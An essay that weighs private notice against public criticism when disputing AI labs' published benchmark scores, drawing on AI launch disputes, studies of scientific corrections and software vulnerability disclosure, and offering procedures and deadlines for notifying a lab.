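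Differences in power can also be a reason to give notice. dynomight raises this worry about his own proposal, using the example of a national newspaper columnist who devotes a column to demolishing a school pupil's article. OpenAI and xAI can both defend themselves, but if OpenAI accused a twenty-person start-up of faking a benchmark, the start-up might lose its investors before it had finished checking its own logs.

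The last argument is that a launch table is already part of a public conversation. *Poll advance notice of critical posts* covered criticism that could seriously damage a reputation if people read it without a reply. It left out replies to an organisation's own recent reports and posts, because these continue a conversation that the organisation started. The poll's author left them out to keep the question simple, and wasn't claiming that such replies never need notice. On this view, a rival may respond publicly to a published score as it might to a published argument. The case is stronger if the table contains the rival's own scores. A lab that published those scores without checking them with the rival can hardly insist on a week's notice of the response.

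### A harder line on the leading labs

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think the whole discussion is too friendly, because those involved assume that the critic and the lab share a goal, as two charities might. They argue that the leading labs are racing one another for enormous wealth and power, and so have strong reasons to look careful and open while revealing as little as possible. The labs' employees may be decent people, but they work under great pressure, and critics shouldn't keep giving the companies the benefit of the doubt. On this view, labs will avoid misleading the public only if getting caught does them serious harm, and a private email does them little harm.

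This argument is persuasive about the labs' incentives. A lab that can count on a private warning has less reason to check its charts before a launch, because at worst it will have to change one.

However, punishing labs severely when they are caught also gives them a reason to make themselves harder to catch. Outsiders could see how IQuest-Coder had got its answers because IQuestLab had published its logs. If other labs conclude that publishing logs leads to humiliation, they will stop publishing them. Harsh criticism therefore does the most good when aimed at labs that hide their methods or refuse to correct an error once it has been pointed out. Some people who favour harsh criticism accept this, and would treat a lab more gently if it made a sacrifice to earn trust, such as letting outside evaluators publish without its approval.

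The argument also undermines critics who work for a rival lab. If commercial pressure makes xAI's statements about its own scores unreliable, it also makes OpenAI's statements about xAI's scores unreliable. An employee of one lab will tend to be strict only with the others, while an independent researcher can hold all of them to the same strict standard.

### When the critic is a competitor

A lab that settles its concerns about a rival's test results privately can appear to be colluding with the rival, and criticizing the results publicly can look like marketing.

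Private correction raises a worry about collusion, partly because outsiders can't see why a complaint was dropped. If one lab privately tells another that a chart is misleading and neither takes it further, the critic may have been wrong, or the other lab may have brought up one of the critic's own charts and both decided to drop the matter. Buyers lose if the labs agree not to embarrass each other, and they have no way of finding out.

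The choice between private notice and public criticism is also partly a legal one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of three rival labs publicly agreed the same day. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions then sued. KSL's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that they don't object to each company deciding on its own to slow down, but say that agreeing to do so together violates antitrust law. These are only the plaintiffs' claims, and an agreement to slow AI development is far more significant than an email about a footnote, but the distinction between deciding alone and agreeing together applies to both.

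Cooperation on testing has also drawn criticism. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model meets it. It adds that American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in early 2026, but hadn't yet replaced them.

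Officials have been more relaxed about the antitrust risk than the labs' lawyers might expect. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said real collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head offered to meet any leading lab with a concern. Mondaq suggests using as a model a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the government said companies could generally share technical information about threats, and contrasted this with information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategy.

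That statement doesn't cover benchmark scores, but it suggests how a sensible critic would separate acceptable private messages from unacceptable ones. "Your chart leaves out our model's score with 64 attempts" is a technical remark about something the other lab has already published, whereas "Take the chart down and we'll say nothing about yours" is a bargain between competitors. So is any discussion of when either company will release its next model. A critic who sends the first kind of message, keeps a copy and sets a date for publishing the criticism has given outsiders little reason to suspect a deal. The date helps by showing that the other lab can't bargain to keep the criticism private.

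The marketing objection came up in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company. One of them, OpenAI's Boaz Barak, wrote on X, "I didn’t want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor". He insisted that his criticism had nothing to do with competition (Al-Sibai, *Ring The Alarm*).

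Readers can't check whether Barak meant this, but they don't need to, because anyone could look for xAI's safety report and see that there wasn't one. Data Colada's writer likewise argues that in academic disputes, even if a critic acts out of hatred, all that matters is whether the criticism is right.

Motives affect which criticisms people get to hear. OpenAI's staff have more reason to announce that xAI left out a safety report than to announce that one of OpenAI's own favourable comparisons leaves something out. Even if all their posts were accurate, a reader who relied on them would end up with too low an opinion of xAI. The best a competitor's employee can do is name their employer, as Barak did, and apply the same test to their own company's publications. Staying silent would be worse, because others may not find the fault.

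In the Grok 4 dispute, Al-Sibai's article also raises the possibility that xAI had done no safety research at all, which readers couldn't check. Only xAI knew whether it had tested the model, so a critic who wanted to make that accusation should have asked the company first. But a critic could say immediately that xAI had published nothing.

### How long to wait: a simple model

The arguments so far pull in different directions, and a little arithmetic helps to compare them. The model below is an invented illustration, and so are its numbers. A critic intends to publish, and has to decide whether to give the lab D days' notice first. Let

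- p be the chance that the concern is right,
- q the chance that notice exposes the mistake if the concern is wrong,
- F the harm done by a false accusation,
- H the harm done by each extra day that a wrong score stays uncorrected.

Notice prevents a false accusation only if the concern is wrong and the lab can show it, which has a probability of (1−p)·q. On average, then, it avoids harm of (1−p)·q·F. If the concern is right, notice leaves the wrong score in place for another D days, at an average cost of p·H·D. It is worth giving when

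(1−p)·q·F > p·H·D.

Take a critic who is 80% sure, with q = 0.9, F = 100 and H = 2. A false accusation then does as much harm as fifty days of the wrong score. The left side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 and the right side is 1.6 for each day, so notice pays up to about 11 days. If the wrong score does five times as much harm each day (H = 10), notice pays only up to about 2 days. The result depends even more on how sure the critic is:

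| Chance that the concern is right | Longest worthwhile notice, H = 2 | Longest worthwhile notice, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 days | 9 days |
| 80% | 11 days | 2 days |
| 95% | 2.4 days | 11 hours |
| 99% | 11 hours | 2 hours |

An overconfident critic will therefore give too little notice. One who feels 95% sure but should be 80% sure will allow two days when eleven would have been worthwhile. Competitors are especially likely to be overconfident because they want the concern to be right. They are also likely to set F too low, since most of the harm from a false accusation falls on others. A rival's employee who estimates these numbers should probably ask a colleague with no stake in the launch to estimate them too.

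The critic can also reduce F by claiming less. Saying "We get a different number, and here are our settings" does little damage if the difference turns out to have an innocent explanation. With F = 10 instead of 100, the critic in the first example who is 80% sure needs to wait only about a day. "They cheated" has a much larger F and usually a smaller p, so the same evidence can justify publishing the modest claim today and holding back the accusation.

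In the model, a wrong score does the same harm every day, but a launch gets most of its attention in the first week. Giving notice therefore does the most harm just after a launch, and a critic who finds an error two months later does very little harm by waiting. The model also has the lab using the whole notice period. If half of all labs would correct the score after two days, a seven-day notice delays the correction by only 4.5 days on average. However, the lab needs time to look into the complaint, so q will be close to zero for a notice of two hours.

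The most serious omission is the chance that the critic never publishes. Suppose that a wrong score would stay up for 100 more days if nobody spoke, and that a critic who gives notice has a 10% chance of losing interest or giving in to pressure. In the first example, this adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 × 100 = 16, which cancels almost all of the benefit of 18. A critic who isn't confident of publishing on the planned date may do better to publish at once, in modest terms.

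The model also leaves out retaliation, what other people learn from a public argument, and the chance that the lab will use the notice period to change the score without telling anyone.

### What should decide

The critic should first ask whether the evidence is already public. If anyone can see the fault in the lab's own chart, the lab has no private information that could disprove it, and somebody else will probably point it out soon, so private notice achieves little. OpenAI's staff had no duty to write to xAI before pointing out that the Grok 3 chart omitted the cons@64 score for OpenAI's model.

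The strength of the evidence matters most when the critic relies on a rerun, because the critic has to guess how the lab ran its test. In that case, giving the lab about a week's notice is a reasonable default. The critic should also ask the lab before making any claim about what its staff knew or intended. Boris Power needed to ask before using the phrase "cheat and deceive", though not before complaining about the chart.

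A critic can give the lab less than a week to reply if the matter is urgent, such as when a customer is about to sign a contract or a regulator is about to rely on the score. Wanting to publish the story first doesn't count as urgency, because that is the critic's own interest.

A more serious error isn't always a stronger reason to publish quickly. If a safety test has understated what a model can do, delay may be dangerous, but publishing the details could show people how to misuse the model. The critic then has good reason to contact the lab at once and to disclose that there is a problem before disclosing the method.

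Finally, the lab's past conduct should affect how much notice it gets. A lab that answers questions and corrects its tables openly should get the full week, and perhaps a few more days if it asks. If the lab has ignored earlier messages, or quietly changed scores after receiving them, the critic should save a copy of the page before writing and allow a day or two at most.

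## What private and public reports have achieved in science and software security

The AI disputes described so far are single cases. IQuestLab corrected its coding score after outsiders publicly exposed the leaked answers, but nobody can know whether a private email would have had the same effect. Comparing the two approaches would take many similar complaints, some public and some private, and a count of the corrections that followed. Researchers have made such counts for scientific papers and software security flaws.

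### Complaints about scientific papers

Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, compared 274 papers whose problems he had described online with 223 whose problems stayed private. Paul Brookes, a researcher at the University of Rochester Medical Center, ran an anonymous blog about suspicious data from July to December 2012. Readers sent him papers, mostly in the life sciences, in which the same image typically seemed to stand for two different experiments. He checked the images himself before accepting a complaint. In January 2013 legal threats forced him to close the site, which left him with a backlog of papers that he hadn't yet posted. By December 2013 the two groups had fared very differently:

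| | Publicised | Private only |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 274 | 223 |
| Retracted | 16 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| Corrected | 47 (17.2%) | 5 (2.2%) |
| Research groups responsible for the papers | 75 | 62 |
| Research groups with at least one paper corrected or retracted | 28 | 6 |

Overall, journals corrected or retracted 23% of the publicised papers and 3.1% of the others.

Brookes's informants had also sent their complaints about both groups to the journals, the universities and the funders, so he was comparing a private complaint on its own with a private complaint plus a public post. His result is a good reason to go public if a private message achieves nothing, but it doesn't count against sending the message first.

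The two groups also differed in other ways. Brookes argues that he didn't select the papers, because he would eventually have posted them all. However, some of the private complaints reached him in November and December, when he was still posting, so he may have posted the clearest cases first. The papers in the private group were nearly three years older on average, and journals were more likely to correct newer papers. Brookes suggests this may be because the US Office of Research Integrity has a six-year limit on investigating misconduct. Journals also had less time to deal with the private complaints, about 11 to 13 months compared with 12 to 17 for the publicised ones.

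For some papers, Brookes had only an anonymous informant's word that the journal knew about the problem. This uncertainty affects the private group more, because a journal that never received the email could still learn of a publicised problem from the blog, but had no other way to hear of a private one.

Counting papers individually also accounts for part of the sevenfold difference. Each research group had between three and four suspicious papers on average, and a university that investigates one will often look at the rest. Counted by research group, 37% of the public set had at least one paper corrected or retracted, against 10% of the private set. This roughly fourfold difference is still too large to attribute to chance, and the differences in age and timing probably don't explain all of it. Publicity very likely helped, but how much is uncertain. Brookes couldn't release the names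 of the papers, so others can't easily recheck his figures, and he had an interest in the result because he owned the blog.

More than three quarters of the publicised papers still had no correction or retraction when the study ended. Some of the complaints may have been wrong. Journals rarely announce that they have investigated a paper and found nothing wrong, so outsiders can't tell a rejected complaint from an ignored one. The same is true when an AI lab receives a private message but neither changes its table nor replies.

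One of the paper's anecdotes describes a silent edit, an unannounced change to a published result. A critic had reported fabricated data in a supplementary file. Three months later, someone whose internet address pointed to the lead author's city insisted that the report was wrong and demanded its removal. That same day, the critic found a new version of the file on the journal's website, with the suspicious data replaced and no correction notice. More than a year later, the journal still hadn't acknowledged the change. A silent edit can make the critic look like a liar, because anyone who checks the accusation will find nothing wrong with the file.

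The 3.1% is a poor guide to how often AI labs respond to private complaints. Many journals have a policy of ignoring anonymous letters, partly to stop scientists from sabotaging their competitors. A rival lab's employee who writes under their own name about one number on a web page should have a better chance of an answer. The lab can also correct its own page in minutes, whereas a journal may have to wait for a university to investigate. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because labs care at least as much as universities about what people say of them in public.

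### Letters to medical journals

Brookes's informants were anonymous and often implied misconduct. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports what happened to critics who gave their names, stuck to the facts and used the official channel.

Before a clinical trial starts, its researchers must register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure. If they later drop some outcomes and add others, readers can't tell whether they chose the ones that came out well, much as an AI lab might choose its benchmarks after seeing the scores. A reporting standard called CONSORT allows such changes as long as the researchers declare them in the paper.

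The COMPare team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. On average, each paper contained 5.4 new outcomes that it didn't declare as new. The team found breaches of CONSORT in 58 trials and wrote to the journal about each, generally within two weeks of publication. The letters made no comment on the researchers' motives. The team then followed the journals' responses for a year:

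| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | 150 days |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | none (online) |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | none (online) |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%), with a median delay of 99 days. They issued formal corrections for only two trials. The *BMJ* corrected the outcomes of one, and *Annals* corrected a statement about whether readers could obtain the other's protocol (its detailed plan).

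Goldacre and colleagues prepared their letters carefully, taking between one and seven hours to check each trial. They know of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they reported. The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of one trial. The team says the journal was wrong about all six, and that in one case its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. The team is judging its own dispute, but it published its data sheets and correspondence so that others could check.

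The COMPare team put its data online as it went along and posted its letters after four weeks, and reporters covered the project, so it was not a test of private correction. The journals corrected very little despite this public pressure, which suggests that publicity by itself does not produce corrections.

The results may differ from Brookes's because the complaints were of a different kind. Using the same image for two experiments is plainly a problem, but some editors didn't accept that an undeclared outcome was a fault. The *New England Journal of Medicine* appeared on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals, but told the team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also said it had no space to report every planned outcome, although the papers included many unplanned ones.

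AI labs have the same two kinds of dispute. A lab that has published the wrong number will probably agree that it made an error. A lab that compares its model's score from 64 attempts with a rival's score from one may reply that everybody does it, which is roughly how xAI's co-founder responded. Private notice does little to settle such a disagreement, and publicity helps only if readers care about the omitted test condition.

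In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed how the criticised researchers responded. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters, and nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers denied errors plainly visible in their papers. Others explained how hard it is to run a trial, attacked the critics personally, or denied that they had meant to manipulate the results, though the letters hadn't accused them of this. One team found it "difficult to appreciate their focus on the negative aspects of published studies".

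COMPare's members decided which replies were problematic, and another reader might have judged some of those replies less harshly. COMPare also sent its letters to the journals, so the researchers replied in print. People who might admit a mistake in private often defend themselves in public. We can't tell from COMPare how many of these researchers would have admitted a mistake in private, because it had no comparison group of trials whose researchers were asked privately first.

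The editors' attitude also influenced the trials' researchers. *Annals* posted the same comment under four of COMPare's five letters, cautioning readers against relying on the project's assessments. After that, none of the researchers answered the team's concerns about their outcomes. But in April 2016 *Annals* began requiring researchers to supply protocols for publication with all future trials. It told reporters that it had planned this before COMPare complained. If the criticism contributed to this change, it affected the journal's rules more than the papers it was about, and a count of corrected papers would not show that effect.

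Letters to a journal would be too slow to be much use after an AI launch. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to send a letter, but it printed some of COMPare's letters more than six months after the trial appeared. Most people who were going to read the paper had probably done so by then. A late correction to a medical trial still does some good because the trial can guide treatment for years, but a correction to a launch table six months later will usually concern a model that its maker has already replaced. Lab staff can avoid the delay by posting online, as OpenAI's staff did about Grok 3.

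Research on a smaller field gives further reason for caution about correction rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* examined experiments on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. It found 243 papers with suspicious images. Nobody had previously flagged 231 of them, privately or publicly, although some were more than ten years old. AI labs' headline scores get far more attention because competitors examine them on the day of release, but obscure rows in a table may not.

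The same researchers looked at 55 papers that journals had already corrected and found that nine still had faulty images. Brookes would have counted each of those nine as a success. The researchers want publishers to act on their findings, but accept that a comment on PubPeer, a website where anyone can discuss a published paper, does not by itself justify immediate action by an editor.

### Security flaws in software

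Software companies resemble AI labs more closely than journals do, because a company that makes a mistake also decides whether to fix it. Someone who finds a security flaw can tell the company alone or tell everyone. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) examines how this choice affects the time a company takes to release a patch, or repair. It combines records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, with those of CERT/CC, an American centre that receives reports and passes them on to the companies.

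They estimated that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. For example, if a company had a 10% chance of patching a secret flaw in a given week, disclosure would raise that chance to about 24%. Companies also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies were slower to deal with flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC. They suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with the companies and gave them useful analysis. The threat of publication may also have sped up the companies' response. CERT/CC's policy was to publish a flaw after a set period, whether or not the company had fixed it, so a company that got a private report from the centre knew it couldn't keep the flaw secret for long.

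*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is a later version of this research, published in a journal. The team also released its data, which covers flaws from 2001 to 2003, and a blogger reanalysed it in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). The data at first seemed to contradict the research, because companies had fixed the privately reported flaws sooner. The blogger's explanation was that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first.

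To allow for this, he fitted a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which patches appear. After accounting for severity, year and type of company, he concluded that patches took 35% longer after private disclosure. A revised model gave an estimate of 63%.

However, he seems to have read the result backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner. His output has positive coefficients for severe flaws and for open-source software, and Arora and colleagues found that companies patched both faster. The 35% also comes from a positive coefficient, so unless he mislabelled the two groups, patches appeared at a 35% higher rate after private disclosure.

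Even that average hides a large change over time. The blogger's printed coefficients imply that, for a flaw of average severity, private reports led to patches at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. He describes the model's quality as very poor. His analysis therefore doesn't confirm Arora and colleagues' result, and it suggests the answer depends heavily on how researchers adjust for differences between flaws and between years. The 29 days is best treated as one estimate from the early 2000s.

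The same difficulty arises with complaints about AI test results. A critic with overwhelming evidence may feel safe posting it, while a less certain one may ask the lab privately. If public complaints then led to more corrections, that could be because they were better founded.

Publishing a security flaw lets criminals use it, which endangers customers until the company repairs it. Publishing a mistake in a mathematics score endangers nobody, so the lab has little reason to respond if its customers ignore the critic. But programmers have to write and test a patch, while correcting a table takes a few minutes once the lab agrees that it is wrong. For both reasons, the 29 days can't be applied to test scores. The software evidence is more relevant to faulty safety tests, whose details can also be dangerous to publish.

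### What a mistake costs the person who made it

Publicity can only pressure people who expect to lose something by it. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) measured how a retraction affects the reputation of a scientist's earlier work. They took 667 retracted papers whose authors had no other retractions and traced 45,039 earlier papers by the same people. They matched these with other scientists' papers from the same field and year that had been cited at the same rate, then compared the two sets after the retraction.

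When a paper was retracted for an error its authors had not reported themselves, their earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations per year, although nothing was officially wrong with those papers. The loss was 4.7% in the first two years and grew to 12.5% after five or more. When the authors had reported the error to the journal themselves, their earlier papers had no statistically significant loss. In both cases, the retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations in the long run.

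These figures give a rough idea of when it pays to own up. The average retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year. When the authors had not reported the error, their earlier papers together lost another 2.36 a year for each author. Imagine a scientist who has found an error in her own paper and cares only about citations. Owning up costs her 2.88 a year. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody else notices, and 2.88 + 2.36 = 5.24 if somebody does. She should therefore own up if the chance of discovery is greater than

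2.88 / 5.24 ≈ 55%.

When a critic privately tells a researcher about an error and is going to publish it anyway, the error is almost certain to become public, but the researcher still has time to admit it first. A private message from someone who will never publish raises the chance of exposure much less.

This calculation probably overstates the reward for honesty. Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, which may be why readers forgave them. Only 22% of the retractions in their data were self-reported, so the scientists who reported their own errors may also be unusual in other ways. Readers might also be less forgiving of someone who confessed a week after receiving a warning.

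Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found a similar penalty. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by 10% on average compared with those of scientists without retractions. Azoulay and colleagues think this is consistent with readers taking one bad paper as evidence that the scientist's other work was mediocre all along. A customer who learns that one row of a lab's launch table was wrong has the same reason to doubt the other rows.

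A formal retraction seems to reduce a paper's citations much more than a failed replication does. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cuts citations by more than half, though retracted papers still got about two a year. It cites other research in which papers that failed to replicate lost few citations, if any. If customers behave like scientists, a rival that reruns a lab's test and reports a lower score may do the lab little harm, and most of the damage would come when the lab withdrew its score. A lab that expects this has a reason to keep arguing about the test settings instead of withdrawing the score.

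Scientists who want to correct themselves face other obstacles. According to *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, some who tried to correct or retract their own papers met delays and reluctance from journals. Researchers may also hesitate because the public associates retraction with fraud, and the paper suggests a separate label for retractions that authors choose themselves, such as "voluntary withdrawal". An AI lab can correct its own website without anyone's permission, so it has less excuse for being slow.

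The reputational penalty probably works less well on a lab than on a scientist, mainly because it may come too slowly. An inflated score brings a lab attention and customers in the first few weeks, while the citation penalty was less than 5% over the first two years. If trust in a lab falls that slowly, the lab may gain more from the launch than it ever loses. But trust in a lab could fall faster, because business customers can switch to another company's model and competitors will be glad to remind them of the lab's past mistakes. Citation studies can't show which of these effects is larger.

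### How to find out for AI labs

AI cases that reach the press make private notice look less effective than it is. Outsiders usually don't hear about it when a lab fixes a chart because a rival emailed, but they do when the lab refuses and the rival complains on X, so the private messages they know about are mostly the ones that failed. Brookes avoided this problem because he had a list of the private complaints as well as the public ones. To do the same for AI, someone would have to record complaints when critics send them, before anyone knows the result.

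A study would need about 45 public and 45 private complaints to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Brookes found, 23% versus 3.1%. Labs probably respond to private messages more often than journals do, which would make the difference smaller. If labs corrected 60% of the scores that critics challenged publicly and 40% of those challenged privately, the study would need about 100 complaints of each kind.

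In practice it would need more, because a few companies would receive most of the complaints. If one lab's policy is to answer every email and another's is to answer none, you would learn little from thirty complaints to each beyond those two policies. Brookes had 137 research groups to compare, but there are far fewer leading AI labs.

The study would also have to measure speed. Brookes could count a correction after a year as a success, but that would be far too late for a launch table. A better measure would be the number of days from the complaint to a visible correction, with silent edits counted separately.

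Finally, the researcher would have to stop critics from choosing between private and public reports based on the strength of their evidence. An independent group that regularly finds errors in launch tables could toss a coin for each error. On heads it would publish at once, and on tails it would write to the lab and publish a week later. Readers would still see every complaint, with a delay of at most a week for about half of them.

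## How to notify another organisation privately

A private notice should help the lab find its mistake quickly and leave the critic free to publish. Software security researchers have sent such notices for decades. Their written policies are the best guide available, although most of their deadlines are too long for errors in test scores.

### What to send, and to whom

The critic should write to whoever measured the score, because a lab that copied the number from someone else can change its own table but can't explain the result. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws, generally uses a company's official contact for security reports. If a lab has no such contact for its scores, the critic can try the head of its evaluation team or someone named in the model's technical report, and copy in a second person in case the first is away. A post on an open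 model's discussion page is public, so it isn't private notice. The critic's employer should choose one person to send the message, or the lab may receive several versions of the same complaint.

The notice should contain:

- the exact claim, with the address of the page and a saved copy of it
- the critic's own result, with the number of runs and the spread between them
- the settings, including the checkpoint, harness, number of attempts, reasoning effort and treatment of failed requests
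- logs from the critic's runs, and a request for the lab's results on each question
- the correction that the critic wants, written out in full.

Project Zero often includes corrected code with its reports. Someone reporting a problem with a test score can similarly send a footnote for the lab to paste into its page. The lab can act on "Please add that Grok 3 had 64 attempts" in five minutes, without the argument over the word "misleading" that "Please fix your misleading chart" would start.

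The critic should claim no more than is needed to justify the correction, and should phrase the claim as a question if the lab may have information that would settle it.

The critic can safely promise to publish the lab's reply next to the criticism. CERT/CC, an American vulnerability reporting centre, posts companies' statements under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* even when they contradict its own assessment. It also tries to tell companies before it publishes anything. But the critic shouldn't promise to keep the complaint secret, wait until the lab agrees, or let the lab edit the text.

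Before sending anything, the critic should save a copy of the lab's page in case the lab edits it without saying so. The critic should also keep the message, every reply, notes of any calls and the raw test results, which may be impossible to reproduce if the lab updates the model. If the critic drops the complaint, a dated note explaining why will help answer any later suspicion of a deal between the two companies.

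### Deadlines in software security

Project Zero gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it, and then publishes the details. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. It may allow up to 14 extra days, but only if the company commits to releasing the fix in that time.

CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It thinks large organisations already find this deadline hard to meet and a shorter one wouldn't help. RCE Security, a smaller security firm, has a stricter *Disclosure Policy*. Its first deadline is 14 days, and the firm publishes immediately if the company it notified hasn't answered by then. It says that in 95% of its past cases, a company that was silent for 14 days was unlikely to answer at all.

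| Policy | Usual deadline | Reasons to publish sooner | Reasons to wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Attackers are already using the flaw (7 days) | A repair is due within 14 more days |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Attacks, or an especially serious threat | The repair needs a hard change, such as a new technical standard |
| RCE Security | 14 days | None stated | The company answers with sound reasons (up to 45 days) |

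Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting companies decide when to publish flaws. Many repairs had taken over six months, and some never came. Google Project Zero added a grace period to its 90-day deadline in February 2015, and counts 1,927 flaws from then until July 2025. Companies repaired 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a repair.

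So companies usually meet a firm deadline when they believe it will be enforced. But these figures are Google's own and have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies deal with its reports before those that have no deadline. Part of its success may therefore come from getting ahead of other reports, which wouldn't work if everyone set deadlines.

In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement lists the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial mainly helps companies that build on other companies' products. For example, a phone maker may be slow to pass on a fix that its chip supplier has already written, and it can learn from an early announcement that it should watch for one.

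Several of the reports listed on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page went to Apple, one of Google's main competitors. Google can report a rival's mistakes without seeming to seek publicity because Project Zero follows a published rule. It reports flaws in Google's own products through the same process that outsiders use. An AI lab that regularly checks its rivals' scores could do the same by publishing its notice policy in advance and applying it to its own results tables.

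Early announcements would work less well for test scores than for software, where Willis hopes that news of a flaw no longer alarms anyone. An entry reading "xAI, Grok 3, AIME score" would look like an accusation before xAI had answered, and if the complaint was wrong, the announcement would already have done much of the harm. A neutral body could perhaps run such a list if it included every complaint against every lab, because a single entry would then mean little.

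A critic who only wants to be able to prove the date of a notice can post a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal what the notice contains, but anyone who later sees the notice can use the hash to check that the text hasn't changed.

### How long to give an AI lab

An AI lab can correct its page much faster than a software company can write and distribute a fix, so it needs time only to investigate. A wrong score also misleads people from the day it appears, so the closest comparison is a security flaw that attackers are already using, for which Project Zero allows 7 days.

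In a dispute over a rerun, a week is usually long enough for the lab's engineers to read their logs and repeat at least part of the test. The critic should count from a working day, because a notice sent on Friday evening before a public holiday gives the lab only three or four working days.

Project Zero's grace period is about a sixth of its 90-day deadline. A sixth of a week is roughly one day, which is too short to rerun a long coding benchmark, so three or four days would be more sensible. A longer grace period would use up most of the time when people are paying attention to the launch.

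A mistake in a safety test may need two disclosure dates, one for saying publicly that the result is unreliable and a later one for publishing the details. Suppose a lab reports that its model can't help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a rival finds that the model fails only because the test gave it a broken search tool. A week after notifying the lab, the rival could say publicly that the result is unreliable, but hold back the details for 45 days while the lab repairs the test and adds safeguards. If the details would still be dangerous after that, the rival should give them to an independent evaluator instead of publishing them.

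### When the lab stalls

The critic should give the publication date in the first message and count the notice period from the day it is sent, so that the lab cannot use the notice to block publication. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from its first attempt to contact the company, even if the company doesn't respond.

The critic should also write the public post before sending the notice, and have the employer's lawyers read both. Lawyers who first see the post on the day of publication may hold it up for longer than the rival lab ever could. The critic can then decide in advance how to respond to whatever the lab does:

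| What the lab does | What the critic does |
|---|---|
| Doesn't answer | Publishes on the date and mentions the silence |
| Asks for more time | Agrees once, if the lab explains what it is checking and when it will finish |
| Shows that the score is right | Drops the complaint, and publishes the explanation if other people may have the same doubt |
| Rejects the complaint without evidence | Publishes at once, with the lab's reply |
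| Corrects the page and says so | Thanks the lab |
| Corrects the page silently | Publishes at once, with the saved copy |

Publishing early is reasonable once the lab has refused to fix anything, because waiting gives it no further chance to do so. When a company refuses to repair a flaw, Google Project Zero makes its report public and adds an assessment of the company's answer. The team says companies have examined its reports much more carefully as a result. The notice should state that a rejection, even a one-line denial, will lead to early publication.

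Labs will still take deadlines seriously if a critic rarely extends them, and does so only for reasons that would convince an outsider. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in the design of computer processors, which took 216 days.

### Competition law and confidential information

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs should avoid agreeing not to criticise each other's charts, or agreeing to stop reporting a benchmark on which both their models do badly.

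A critic who follows the 2014 cybersecurity statement's distinction between technical and commercial information can ask how many attempts the model had at each question, but not what the lab paid for computing power. They can ask for the token limit instead. The critic would be wise not to publish on the day their employer launches a competing model, but they must not tell the rival why they chose the date, because that would reveal the launch date.

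The lab may also share confidential information that the critic didn't ask for. Under European law, if a company receives a competitor's confidential plans and stays in the market, the authorities can presume that it used them unless it clearly objected. If the lab answers, "This won't matter after our next release in three weeks," the critic should reply that it doesn't want to know about future releases, and should tell its own lawyers about the message.

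Signing a broad non-disclosure agreement is also risky, because it could prevent the critic from publishing even what it already knew. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of such an agreement before they report a flaw. If the lab will show its logs only under an agreement, the critic can suggest that the lab show them instead to an independent evaluator who is free to publish a conclusion.

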